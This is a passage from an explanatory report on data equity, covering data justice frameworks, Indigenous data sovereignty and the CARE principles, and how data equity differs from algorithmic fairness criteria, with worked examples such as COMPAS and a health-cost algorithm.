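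The reply is that the checklist makes teams state choices that might otherwise stay hidden. Without it, the bank might never have said whom its model favours. Once the goal is in writing, a regulator or a customer can object to it. Teams can also fail by their own standard. Krause's team set out to reflect the women's view of the dairy program but produced a model that reflected the team's own view. But it was the women's opinion of the program that exposed the mistake, and the team had already been trying hard to avoid it.

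The reply works only if someone outside the team sees the answers. The checklist includes a question about whether a choice was transparent, but teams do not have to publish their answers, and Krause tells them they do not need to use every tool.

Krause also applies a stricter standard than the definition requires. A school district in Texas wanted to compare the dropout rates of Black, Indigenous and Hispanic boys with those of white boys, and learn which of two programs worked better. Krause said this was not an equity-based question, because it made white boys the measure of success and made the other boys responsible for changing. The team and the district changed the question to how well the programs removed barriers that the district had put up. Krause would have had no grounds for rejecting the first version if equity meant only what each team chose.

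One solution is to set a default goal that teams can adapt. Mathematica's *Education-to-Workforce Indicator Framework* (2022), a draft, condenses 32 publications into seven data equity principles. It names people of color and people in poverty as its priority communities, but allows these to vary by place. If a team chose long-standing bank customers instead, outsiders could ask why it departed from the published default.

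## Data justice and Indigenous data sovereignty

Scholars of data justice judge data practices by their effect on power, rights and social justice. They focus mainly on the decision about whom to study and why, which a team has already made when it sets its own equity goal. The field took shape in the 2010s, largely at Cardiff University and at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, in reaction to debates that dealt mostly with privacy, security and efficiency. *Data justice* (Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero, 2022) describes it as a shift towards an explicit concern with social justice, beyond digital rights.

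### Power before data quality

A hypothetical city loses $2 million a year to overpaid benefits and $20 million a year to employers who underpay their taxes. It builds a database of its 10,000 benefit claimants. The database includes every claimant, every figure is correct, and the model that flags likely overpayments is equally accurate for every racial group. The city recovers $1 million. A coverage check and a bias audit would both find nothing wrong. But the city never built a database of employers, and no amount of work on the claimants' records would reveal that.

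Someone decides whom to examine before any data exist, and better data then help a city do what it had already chosen. This is the best argument for treating equity as a question of power before one of data quality. David Leslie and colleagues argue in *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* that a perfectly engineered system can make injustice worse in the hands of an oppressive government or company. They would ask whether a use of data will "enable or disable oppression" before asking how to repair a system.

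They distinguish several kinds of power. An agency that scores claimants and acts on the scores has decision-making power. Agenda-setting power is the ability to limit the options that others can consider, as the city did when it chose to check claimants rather than employers. Ideological power is harder to see because it leads people to accept their place as natural, as claimants would if they assumed that the poor are obviously the ones to check. Normalising power works through experts and official routines that make existing arrangements seem ordinary.

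Whoever holds good data can also control what others find out. The Alan Turing Institute's *Equity*, a teaching page based on the same work, gives the example of Uber, which claimed that its services reduced traffic congestion. Uber had to retreat from this claim in 2019, but outsiders had found it difficult to challenge the company's claims without its data. Uber published a dashboard, but it limited the questions researchers could ask. When New York's taxi regulator proposed collecting more ride data and publishing it, Uber objected on privacy grounds. The objection had some merit because detailed trip records can identify people, though Uber's staff had used an internal tool to spy on customers.

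Unequal power is not always the first problem to fix. If a hospital's pulse oximeters read too high for Black patients, it will treat some of them late even if it wants to treat them well, and a more accurate device would help those patients whoever ran the hospital. A data justice scholar could reply that someone with power chose the people the device was tested on, which may explain the error, but patients would still need accurate readings.

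### Linnet Taylor's three pillars

In 2017 Linnet Taylor, a researcher at Tilburg, defined data justice in terms of how fairly the digital data that people produce lead others to see, represent and treat them. Taylor's framework has three pillars: visibility, engagement with technology, and non-discrimination. For a benefit claimant in the invented city, they might mean this:

- **Visibility:** the claimant appears in the records, which is necessary to get paid, but can keep the rest of their life private.
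- **Engagement with technology:** the claimant can use the city's app and gain from it, or refuse it without losing any money.
- **Non-discrimination:** the city protects the claimant from unfair treatment based on data, and the claimant can challenge a decision.

Taylor's visibility pillar differs from representation equity in the four-facet scheme of Jagadish and colleagues. They define representation equity by comparing the record with the world, so an accurate record satisfies it. Under Taylor's framework, a person may reasonably want less visibility than an accurate record would give them. Data Smart Schools' *What is 'data justice'?* (2019) quotes Taylor on "the need to opt out of data collection or processing", which has no counterpart among the four facets.

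Leslie and colleagues find these pillars valuable but too narrow. They argue that adopting a technology, benefiting from it and opting out of it are fairly passive, and that people can also help design systems and write the rules. They also think that starting from data technology makes its development look inevitable. Their criticism applies to the claimants, who could all be free to refuse the app and still have no say in whether the city investigates them or the employers.

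### Five kinds of data justice

Richard Heeks, who studies technology and development at the University of Manchester, approached data justice through aid and development projects. *Data Justice For Development*, by Heeks and Renken, identifies three mainstream perspectives (instrumental, procedural, and distributive or rights-based) and several critiques of them, including a structural one. Heeks later treated structural data justice as a separate kind. His Global Development Institute blog post defines five kinds, listed below with a slum-mapping project as an example.

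| Kind | What it concerns | What it might mean for the map |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Fairness in how people handle the data | Surveyors record every lane with the same care |
| Instrumental | Fairness in the results of using the data | Water pipes go where the map shows most need |
| Rights-based | Basic data rights, such as representation, privacy, access and ownership | Residents appear on the map and can get a copy |
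| Structural | How far interests and power in wider society support fair outcomes | Residents have enough influence to make the council act |
| Distributive | How equal the outcomes are, across all the other kinds | Outsiders do not gain far more than residents |

A project can succeed by one measure and fail by another. *Datafication, development and marginalised urban communities* (Heeks and Shekhar, 2019) examines four projects that mapped slums and other informal settlements in cities of the global South. The projects brought residents real but incremental gains. Outside organisations and wealthier communities gained more, so relative inequality rose.

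In a hypothetical case, a map raises the income of slum households from $100 to $105 a month and that of nearby landowners from $1,000 to $1,100. The households are better off, but the gap has grown from $900 to $995. Many residents would still want the map. The structural question is why the landowners could gain so much from it. *A Structural Model and Manifesto for Data Justice for International Development* deals with both "power over" and "power to". Here, these would mean the landowners' hold over the residents and the residents' ability to use the map.

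### Equity as one of six pillars

Leslie and colleagues thought early data justice research had focused too much on surveillance and the data economy, and relied too heavily on Western ideas. In 2022 they proposed six pillars: power, equity, access, identity, participation and knowledge. The equity pillar has four parts.

The first, as mentioned earlier, is that better data serve equity only partly, and a team should begin by asking whether to collect them at all. This question matters most when the data will be used to intervene in the lives of people whom institutions have long treated badly, because the decision to collect data can itself be unjust. In the invented city, the team would ask it before entering any claimants in the database.

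Leslie and colleagues also call for changing long-standing patterns of domination. They write that people with power and privilege "must be compelled" to respond to those whom existing structures have marginalised. The World Economic Forum's "shared responsibility" is much gentler, because it depends on powerful organisations accepting it.

The remaining two parts concern what analysts measure. Leslie and colleagues oppose statistics that describe a group mainly by its problems, and they call for "measurement justice", in which communities set positive goals and analysts look for strengths. A child welfare agency might stop predicting which families will fail and instead study what helped similar families do well. Leslie and colleagues recognise that finding patterns of success requires data about people's lives, and that the families concerned may already have far too much on file.

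### Statistics that dwell on deficit

Indigenous scholars raised the objection to problem-centred statistics. Leslie and colleagues cite a 2016 book edited by Tahu Kukutai and John Taylor (not Linnet Taylor) for the "five Ds": disparity, deprivation, disadvantage, dysfunction and difference. In the opening chapter, *Data sovereignty for indigenous peoples*, Kukutai and Taylor credit the idea to Maggie Walter, an Aboriginal scholar who searched Google for "indigenous statistics" and found an overwhelming focus on those five things.

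Walter, in *Data Politics and Indigenous Representation in Australian Statistics*, accepts that the statistics on Aboriginal people may be real, but asks how people use them and whom they serve. Converting unemployment or illness into figures makes them look like neutral facts about a people, cut off from the colonial history that produced them. Most other Australians have little contact with Aboriginal people and rely on the figures instead. Readers then conclude that Aboriginal people cause their own difficulties and that the rest of society need not change.

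In a 2014 study, Weatherburn attributed the high imprisonment of Indigenous Australians mainly to their offending, and traced that offending to factors such as poor parenting, unemployment and leaving school early. Walter argues that Weatherburn mistook correlation for cause, and that poverty, offending and imprisonment are all part of the same pattern of inequality.

The evidence that deficit statistics shape attitudes is weaker. Walter used a 2007 national survey of 2,699 people, leaving out the 34 who identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. Only 45% agreed that past and continuing disadvantage justified extra government help. About 9% mixed regularly with Aboriginal people, and their attitudes did not differ significantly from those of people who knew none. Walter infers that public discussion must be the main influence on attitudes, and that the five Ds are central to it.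 But the model did not include which statistics people had seen, and it explained only about 11% of the variation in attitudes. Family, politics or schooling could also explain the result.

Statistics about disadvantage also help the people they describe. Campaigners needed the liver cancer rates of Laotian Americans because those rates showed a disparity. *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), a draft study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, warns that without disaggregated data, Indigenous peoples struggle to present their needs to governments or judge whether programs work. Norway does not break down its statistics by ethnicity, partly because of past misuse, so it has no general basis for statistics on the Sami. This prevents official tables from describing the Sami as a problem, but also from showing how they are faring.

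Walter does not want to abandon statistics or invent special statistical techniques. Walter's later label, "BADDR" data, makes the complaint more specific. The Lowitja Institute's *Taking Control of Our Data* (2024) explains that it stands for data that are blaming, aggregate, decontextualised, deficit-based and restricted in access. Health researchers would recognise two of these faults, since data that lump different peoples together, or that those peoples cannot get, fail most definitions of data equity. Disaggregation would separate the peoples but would not remove the blame, because a government can publish a separate table of failures for every community.

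### Indigenous data sovereignty and the CARE principles

Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about their members, lands and knowledge. The UN Expert Mechanism distinguishes this right from Indigenous data governance, the rules and structures that Indigenous peoples use to control this data. Only Indigenous peoples can realise this right, but a government or company that holds their data can adopt the rules and structures.

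First Nations in Canada developed an early version of Indigenous data sovereignty in the 1990s, called OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession). Since 2010 the First Nations Information Governance Centre has certified research projects, surveys and information systems that apply it. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, does not name a right to data, but advocates find one in its articles on self-determination, participation in decisions and control of cultural heritage. Kukutai and Taylor point out that counting an Indigenous "population" may be enough to deliver services to citizens, but provides little information about the rights of "peoples", who have their own institutions.

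In the same book, Matthew Snipp sets three conditions for decolonising data. Indigenous peoples must be able to decide who counts as a member, the data must reflect their interests and priorities, and they must control the content of the data and access to them.

The open data movement brought a new problem. Researchers increasingly follow the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Archaeologists who map a nation's sacred sites could satisfy all four by publishing the coordinates in a standard format, and looters could then download them. Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020), in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, describe how a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, responded in 2018. Participants thought that existing frameworks covered the data themselves well enough, so they wrote principles about people and purpose, for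 use alongside FAIR:

| CARE principle | What it requires | What it might mean for the map |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Indigenous peoples can use the data and gain from them | The nation uses the map to oppose a damaging road |
| Authority to control | They decide the rules for governing the data, including data others hold | The nation decides who sees the coordinates |
| Responsibility | Data users build respectful relationships and the community's own skills | The archaeologists train local mapmakers and use the nation's place names |
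| Ethics | Indigenous peoples assess harms, benefits and future uses by their own values | The nation judges the risk of looting, and may keep some sites off the map |

Benefit-sharing is therefore only one of the four CARE principles. A company that paid a generous fee for the coordinates without asking the nation's permission would still violate the principle of authority. Carroll and colleagues count the Smithsonian Institution among the early adopters of CARE. Its 2019 directive on digital collections recognises that some material may be private to a clan or harmful if outsiders see it. Carroll and colleagues describe this as an opportunity to build in the CARE principles, which falls short of adopting all four.

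A project in Darwin, Australia, shows how community authority can change what data researchers collect. Between 2014 and 2016, Walter and colleagues partnered with Larrakia Nation, which represents the traditional owners of the land where the city stands. The researchers asked Aboriginal people what they thought of Australian society and its values, rather than measuring Aboriginal shortcomings against a white norm.

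The researchers first interviewed 40 people, many of whom felt judged in places like shopping centres. Some also thought that non-Indigenous people endured too much stress and worked too many hours for material success. The team used the interviews to write a survey, which local Aboriginal interviewers conducted face to face with more than 400 people. Most respondents, rich or poor, reported that hostile encounters with non-Indigenous residents were an everyday experience. Standard statistics on unemployment or school attendance don't record these encounters.

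Walter does not report a case in which Larrakia Nation blocked a question, so the partnership is better evidence that new questions produce new findings than that a community can overrule researchers. Community authority is clearer in Canada's National Inuit Health Survey. Inuit governing bodies decided to hold the survey, and Inuit organisations run it from planning to publication. Communities that use the Indigenous Navigator, a set of tools for monitoring their rights, decide whether to publish the results.

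Deciding who speaks for a people can be hard. Diane Smith, another contributor to the 2016 book, argues that groups must first establish who the "self" in self-determination is. If a tribal council refuses a genetic study that most members want, the council has exercised sovereignty, but the members have less say than they would under individual consent. Sovereignty also does not have to mean exclusive control of all data. Hudson, Farrar and McLean write that the Whakatōhea, a Māori tribe, might treat only culturally sensitive data as sovereign and share jurisdiction over the rest.

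Practice falls well short of these principles. The Expert Mechanism found in 2025 that Indigenous peoples lack adequate control over their data, and Indigenous Peoples Rights International repeated the point when announcing an event in July 2026. Technical standards are beginning to appear. The University of Waikato's *Indigenous Data Sovereignty* page lists one from the engineering body IEEE for recording and disclosing where Indigenous peoples' data came from. Without this information, a community may never learn that someone is using its data.

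### One pillar or one root

Leslie and colleagues treat data equity as one part of data justice, so an organisation that achieved equity would still have to address power, access, identity, participation and knowledge. Other writers tend to assume, without arguing for it, that data equity is the broader idea and that data justice is one of the traditions behind it, along with health statistics and database research. The World Economic Forum comes close to this second view when it builds a general framework for data equity on a Māori model.

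The history only partly supports the second view. American campaigners for better racial categories were using the term "data equity" by 2014, before Taylor's framework. The term therefore probably did not come from data justice, though data justice may have influenced later and wider definitions. Work on data equity also influenced data justice, since Leslie and colleagues cite Jagadish and colleagues in their equity pillar.

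Practitioners often ignore the distinction between data justice and data equity. Neely's *Data Justice Guidebook*, written for the charity United Way for Southeastern Michigan, organises data justice around "centering equity" in the data life cycle and ends with a "Data Justice/Equity" checklist. How the two concepts are related matters more when someone wants to stop a project. If equity is part of justice, an unjust purpose can rule out a project however well the team handles the data. If justice is only one of several sources of equity, a team can adopt the coverage check and leave the question of purpose to somebody else.

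### Whether anyone could comply

A demand to end domination is hard to obey because it doesn't specify what would satisfy it. If a regulator told a hospital to overhaul the power imbalances in its data practices, the hospital could add patients to a committee, publish its records or close its research department, and inspectors might disagree about which of these was enough. The hospital also cannot undo colonial history or unequal housing by itself. A requirement to have at least 30 records for every group is much more modest, but an inspector can check it quickly.

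Dencik (2025), in *'Rescuing' data justice?*, argues that governments, companies and campaigners, mainly in Europe, have turned justice into individual rights and technical corrections that suit the market. Companies check their algorithms for bias, and regulators ask for risk assessments. These measures address some real harms, but they also reduce public anger and let the business continue as before. The city in the earlier example could cite its clean bias audit as proof that its search for overpayments was just.

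Dencik wants people to act collectively instead, and draws on the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, who argues that data production can create unjust relations across a whole population even where it violates no individual's rights. Dencik's article contains some evidence against its own thesis. Campaigners in the Netherlands won a court case against the government over SyRI, a data-driven welfare system, because it infringed human rights. A fairly narrow legal test stopped a system that a general appeal against domination might not have stopped. Dencik could answer that a version redesigned to respect those rights might be lawful and still target the poor.

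Neely's guidebook turns the wider demand into questions that a team can answer. Under the guidebook, a team should pause if it cannot say who benefits or finds that the project could harm vulnerable groups. But the first question is whether the work advances the organisation's strategy, and the organisation answers all the questions itself. This is close to what Dencik fears, although a charity that paused harmful projects would be doing some good.

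Much of the objection does not apply to Indigenous data sovereignty, because it specifies who should hold the power. An inspector can check whether a First Nation approved a survey, whether it could have refused, and who holds the files. OCAP certification shows that such checks are possible. The same approach might work wherever people have a body that can act for them. Dencik cites research finding that workplaces with works councils or co-determination laws, which give employees a formal say in decisions, are much better able to deal with data injustices. The claimants in the invented city have no council or tribal government, so someone would have to help them create a body before the city could be required to ask for that body's permission.

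## How data equity differs from algorithmic fairness

The bias audits that Dencik distrusts usually compare a model's results for two or more groups of people. Fairness researchers have proposed many ways to make the comparison, and five come up most often. To see what each requires, suppose a city uses a model to flag people who seem to need a programme of extra medical care. The model flags some people who don't need the care and misses some who do.

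### Five fairness criteria

Demographic parity holds when the model flags the same share of every group. Write Ŷ = 1 for a person whom the model flags, and G for the person's group. For two groups, A and B, the condition is:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the left side is the chance that the model flags someone from group A. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call demographic parity "seriously flawed". A bank could satisfy it by lending to the best applicants from one group and to unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each group. And if the two groups repaid their loans at different rates, demographic parity would rule out a perfectly accurate model.

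Hardt and colleagues propose equalized odds instead, which takes account of people's actual situation. With Y = 1 for a person who needs care and Y = 0 for one who does not, the condition is:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds requires that, in every group, a model find the same share of people in need (y = 1) and wrongly flag the same share of people not in need (y = 0). A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only the first condition.

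Calibration requires that, among people with the same score, the same share turn out to need care in every group. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) also requires that share to match the score, so about 30% of people with a score of 0.3 should need care. If 20% of people with that score needed care in one group and 40% in the other, a doctor would have reason to interpret the score differently depending on the patient's group.

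Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) requires a model to treat similar people similarly. Someone has to decide how far apart any two people are for the task, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model's chances of flagging them may differ by no more than that distance. Two patients 0.1 apart could have chances of 60% and 70%, but not 40% and 70%. The hard part is agreeing on the distances, which Dwork and colleagues want to be public. They imagine that a regulator might set them or a civil rights organisation might propose them.

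Under counterfactual fairness, a prediction about a person must stay the same if that person had belonged to a different group. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. Members of one race also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. The insurer does not use race in setting prices, yet some of these drivers would have owned a different car and paid less if they had belonged to another race. An analyst needs a causal model to apply the criterion, and the data alone usually cannot show whether the model's assumptions about what causes what are correct.

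Researchers disagree about how much counterfactual fairness adds to demographic parity. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any algorithm satisfying counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm satisfying demographic parity can be trivially modified to satisfy counterfactual fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes the equivalence.

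### Why the criteria conflict

In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to have a "high risk" label. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label meant about the same probability of reoffending for both races. Both claims were correct, because ProPublica measured fairness by equalized odds and Northpointe by a form of calibration.

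*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows that a tool like COMPAS could not satisfy both because Black and white defendants had different base rates. A base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome in question. In the data ProPublica used, 51% of Black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants.

Suppose the care programme's model screens two groups of 1,000 people, with 100 people in need in the first and 200 in the second. In both groups it finds 80% of the people in need and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In the first group it flags 80 people correctly and 45 wrongly, so 64% of its flags are right. In the second it flags 160 correctly and 40 wrongly, so 80% are right. The error rates are equal, but a flagged person is more likely to need care in the second group. To lower the second group's figure to 64% while still finding 160 people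 in need, the model would have to wrongly flag 90 people there. That is 11.25% of those who don't need care, compared with 5% in the first group, so the error rates would no longer be equal.

Chouldechova puts the relationship in one equation:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value, or precision) is the share of flagged people who are in need, FPR is the share of people not in need whom the model wrongly flags, and FNR is the share of people in need whom it misses. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ.

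Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for scores. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p. If people in need have an average score of y and everyone else has an average of x, then p = py + (1 − p)x, which rearranges to x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p). Two calibrated groups with different base rates therefore cannot have the same x and the same y unless x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction. The result also applies to scores assigned by human judges.

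### A registry that passes every test

None of this applies when base rates are equal. Suppose a city has 7,000 residents in group A and 3,000 in group B, and 10% of each group need care. The city picks people from a health registry that includes 90% of group A but only 40% of group B, regardless of need. Among the people on the registry, the model again finds 80% of those in need and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

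| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| Residents in need | 700 | 300 |
| People on the registry | 6,300 | 1,200 |
| People on the registry in need | 630 | 120 |
| Correctly flagged | 504 | 96 |
| Wrongly flagged | about 284 | 54 |
| Share of the registry flagged | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Share of flags that are right | 64% | 64% |
| **Share of all residents in need whom the programme reaches** | **72%** | **32%** |

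An auditor who used only the registry data would find that demographic parity, equalized odds and equal precision all hold. Yet the programme reaches 72% of the people in need in group A and 32% in group B. Of the 300 people in need in group B, 180 are not on the registry, and the model misses 24 of the 120 who are.

Improving the model could not close this gap, because even a perfect model would find only the 120 people in need in group B whom the registry records, or 40% of the 300 in need. The city could make the two rates equal by cutting the share of people in need whom the programme reaches in group A to 32%, but that would take care away from 280 people and help nobody in group B. If the registry instead recorded 90% of the people in need in group B, the existing model would reach 216 of them, or 72%.

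Hardt and colleagues call criteria like theirs "oblivious" because they depend only on the prediction, the outcome and the group. With two groups and yes-or-no predictions and outcomes, an auditor needs only eight counts, such as the number of people in group B who need care and are flagged. If the auditor takes all eight from the registry, they exclude anyone who isn't in it.

The results for the other two criteria depend on how the auditor applies them. Individual fairness could hold among people on the registry and still fail across the city, where two equally ill neighbours get different treatment because only one is registered. Dwork and colleagues mention in passing that having only a sample of the people concerned adds a challenge. The programme fails counterfactual fairness if the causal model includes registration, because many of the missing people in group B would have been on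 the registry had they belonged to group A.

### Three more ways to fail

The registry example is a failure of representation equity, one of Jagadish and colleagues' four facets of data equity. Small changes to the example produce failures of the other three. In the versions that follow, everyone in the city is on the registry, so the programme would reach 80% of the people in need in both groups if all went well.

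To illustrate a feature failure, suppose the registry has no field for a condition that accounts for 100 of the 300 people in need in group B. The model finds 80% of the other 200 and flags 5 of the 100 by chance, so it reaches 55% of the people in need in group B, compared with 80% in group A. An auditor who trusts the registry would again calculate equal error rates. But the recorded base rate in group B is now too low, so only 53% of the flags there would look correct, compared with 64% in group A. The auditor might conclude that the model is too generous to group B. This would look like the conflict between criteria over COMPAS, although the true base rates are equal.

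An access failure can happen even when a model misses the same share of people in need in both groups. The model misses 140 in group A and 60 in group B. Suppose that half of those in group A see their file, spot the mistake and get it corrected, perhaps because they have a regular doctor who can look it up. In group B, only one in ten does. The programme then reaches 90% of the people in need in group A and 82% in group B.

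As an example of an outcome failure, suppose the clinic opens only on weekday mornings. Among the people in need whom the model flags, 90% of those in group A can attend, but only 50% of those in group B, where more people work shifts.

| What goes wrong | Facet | Reached in A | Reached in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The registry leaves people out | Representation | 72% | 32% |
| The registry has no field for one condition | Feature | 80% | 55% |
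| Few people in B can get mistakes corrected | Access | 90% | 82% |
| The clinic's hours don't suit people in B | Outcome | 72% | 40% |

In each row, the model has the same error rates for both groups on the data the auditor would normally use. The remedies involve different people: those who run the registry, designed its form, handle appeals or set the clinic's hours. Only the second remedy would necessarily involve retraining the model.

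### The health-cost algorithm

American hospitals use software to pick patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses more attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply software of this type to about 200 million people a year. The companies that make it rarely let outsiders see how it works, but *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied the inputs, the scores and the later health of patients at one large academic hospital.

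Researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified people for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The software did not use race. Even so, Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients with the same score.

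This happened because the developers wanted to identify patients with the greatest health needs but trained the software to predict the next year's medical costs as a stand-in. The score was close to calibrated for cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated how ill they were. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other explanations for the lower spending, including the difficulty of getting to appointments, discrimination and distrust of doctors.

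The study's best-known finding is that correcting the bias would raise Black patients' share of those automatically identified for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation, not a new model. The simulation replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill.

Changing the target had a smaller effect. The researchers trained new models on the hospital's own data. Black patients made up 14.1% of those in the top 3% of scores when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The simulation used patients' actual conditions, while a model has to predict them, which probably explains part of the difference. The chronic-conditions model was also less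 useful for a hospital hoping to cut spending, because patients in its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 29.2% if the hospital had given the same number of places to the patients with the worst predicted health.

Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess to 7,758, a fall of 84%. This was a test on past records, and the researchers were still working with the company on a version for hospitals to use, so the 84% does not measure any change in the care patients received.

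Researchers could treat this case as a problem of either data equity or algorithmic fairness. The hospital's records already contained the diagnoses, so no column was missing, but Jagadish and colleagues define feature equity broadly enough to cover every modelling choice, including the choice of target. Obermeyer and colleagues, however, found the bias using only a standard fairness criterion, calibration, which they checked against health instead of cost.

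The better target would still leave some problems unsolved. A chronic condition counts only after a doctor has diagnosed it, so people who seldom see a doctor will look healthier than they are. The study covered insured patients already receiving primary care, so changing the target would not help an uninsured person, such as the cook with a cough at the beginning of this report, who would have no score.

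### How far fairness research already reaches

Many fairness researchers would object, with good reason, that the registry example is an argument against a version of their field that they gave up years ago.

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, study models that developers adjust for fairness on incomplete records and then apply to a wider population. For example, a bank learns who repays only among the applicants it approved. Suppose it used to be stricter with group B and approved only that group's strongest applicants. A developer now uses the bank's records to set a separate cut-off score for each group, aiming to accept 80% of the creditworthy people in each. The group B borrowers in those records have unusually high scores, so their cut-off is too high. When the bank applies it to every applicant, it rejects more than 20% of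 the creditworthy people in group B.

Kallus and Zhou prove that, under certain conditions, adjusting for fairness on records produced under a biased policy leaves unfairness against the same group the policy harmed. They found this pattern in data from the New York police's stop-and-frisk policy. Where figures for the wider population exist, they show how to correct for the gap by reweighting the available records.

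An auditor can measure equal opportunity as the difference between two groups in the share of qualified people who get a favourable decision. On the registry the difference is zero, but across the whole city, counting unrecorded people as not chosen, it is 40 percentage points. The measure can therefore capture the inequity, provided the auditor includes all the residents in need. The two cases need different remedies. Reweighting can improve a model that the bank will apply to every applicant, but it cannot help the 1,800 people in group B who are missing from the registry, because the city's model never scores them.

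Kusner and colleagues had already considered how records come about. In one of their examples, a city merges a registry of residents with arrest records to predict crime. Arrest records partly reflect where police patrol, so requiring equal opportunity on them would not fix the unfairness. Kusner and colleagues would instead model the differences in policing.

Mehrabi, Huang and Morstatter (2020), in *Statistical Equity*, try to turn equity itself into a formula. They want new decisions to compensate for past ones, so they add the past rate of an outcome in each group to the predicted rate and require equal totals:

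P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) + P(Y = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B) + P(Y = 1 | G = B)

If a bank used to approve 60% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B, it might now approve 40% from A and 60% from B. In tests on two standard datasets, models trained to offset past gaps in this way reduced the combined gap between men and women in past outcomes and predictions more than models trained for demographic parity did, usually with some loss of accuracy. The comparison favoured this approach, however, because the models were trained to reduce the same combined gap that the tests measured.

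Whether the formula makes sense also depends heavily on what Y stands for. It makes sense for loans, where a group that received fewer should perhaps receive more. But one of the two datasets concerned reoffending, and if its records showed men reoffending more often than women, the formula would require the model to label a larger share of women than of men as future offenders. The formula also would not reveal the problem in the registry example, because the recorded rate of need (10%) and the share flagged (12.5%) add up to 22.5% in both groups.

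In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021), Ben Green says he thinks more formulas are the wrong direction. He builds on earlier critics, including Selbst and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that mathematical definitions of fairness overlook its context. Green distinguishes "formal" from "substantive" algorithmic fairness. Formal fairness concerns a single decision in isolation, as when a college admits everyone by the same grades and test scores even though some applicants went to much worse schools. Substantive fairness requires developers and officials to consider the social hierarchy around the decision and whether an algorithm can help reduce it.

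Green recommends reducing both the disparities that exist before the decision and the harm to people the decision goes against. In the city, this would mean registering more of group B and giving everyone who isn't flagged another way to get care, such as a walk-in clinic. Green argues that this approach escapes the conflict between criteria. That is partly true, since the conflict disappears if base rates become equal and matters less if a wrong prediction does little damage. But a judge deciding a case today cannot wait for social conditions to improve, and will still be using a score that fails at least one criterion.

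Some fairness researchers also question whether to build a system at all. In a 2020 *Nature* article, Kusner and Loftus write that a more accurate model for predicting crime would not solve many of the ethical problems of policing, and that some problems call for neither more data nor more automation. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the article alongside the health-cost study in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a reader for a university course. Stoyanovich also helped devise the four facets of data equity, so the two fields share some researchers.

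### How much difference remains

Describing fairness as narrow and equity as broad is therefore too simple. Chouldechova, who proved one of the best-known mathematical results in the field, calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Writers also disagree about which idea contains the other. Quintarelli and colleagues treat equity as one form of fairness, with equality as the other, while Wang and colleagues count fairness among the concepts that make up data equity.

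When a system leads to a decision about people, data equity and algorithmic fairness differ mostly in habit. A fairness audit normally starts with a model and the table its developers used, and the auditor has to make a deliberate effort to ask who is missing from the table. Someone using the four facets of data equity would start with the table and the people missing from it. This matters in practice, because an auditor who never looks beyond the registry will approve a programme that fails two-thirds of the people in need in group B. But a good fairness researcher would look beyond it, and could measure what they found with the field's existing tools.

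A larger difference is that data equity can apply where there is no decision to audit. Suppose the city sells the registry to a drug company for $500,000 and spends the money on roads in another district. No model has flagged anyone, so there are no error rates to compare. Several definitions of data equity would still apply, because they cover who controls data and who gains from them. Green's substantive fairness could also be used to condemn the sale, but it is a theory about when and how to use algorithms, and the sale involves none.

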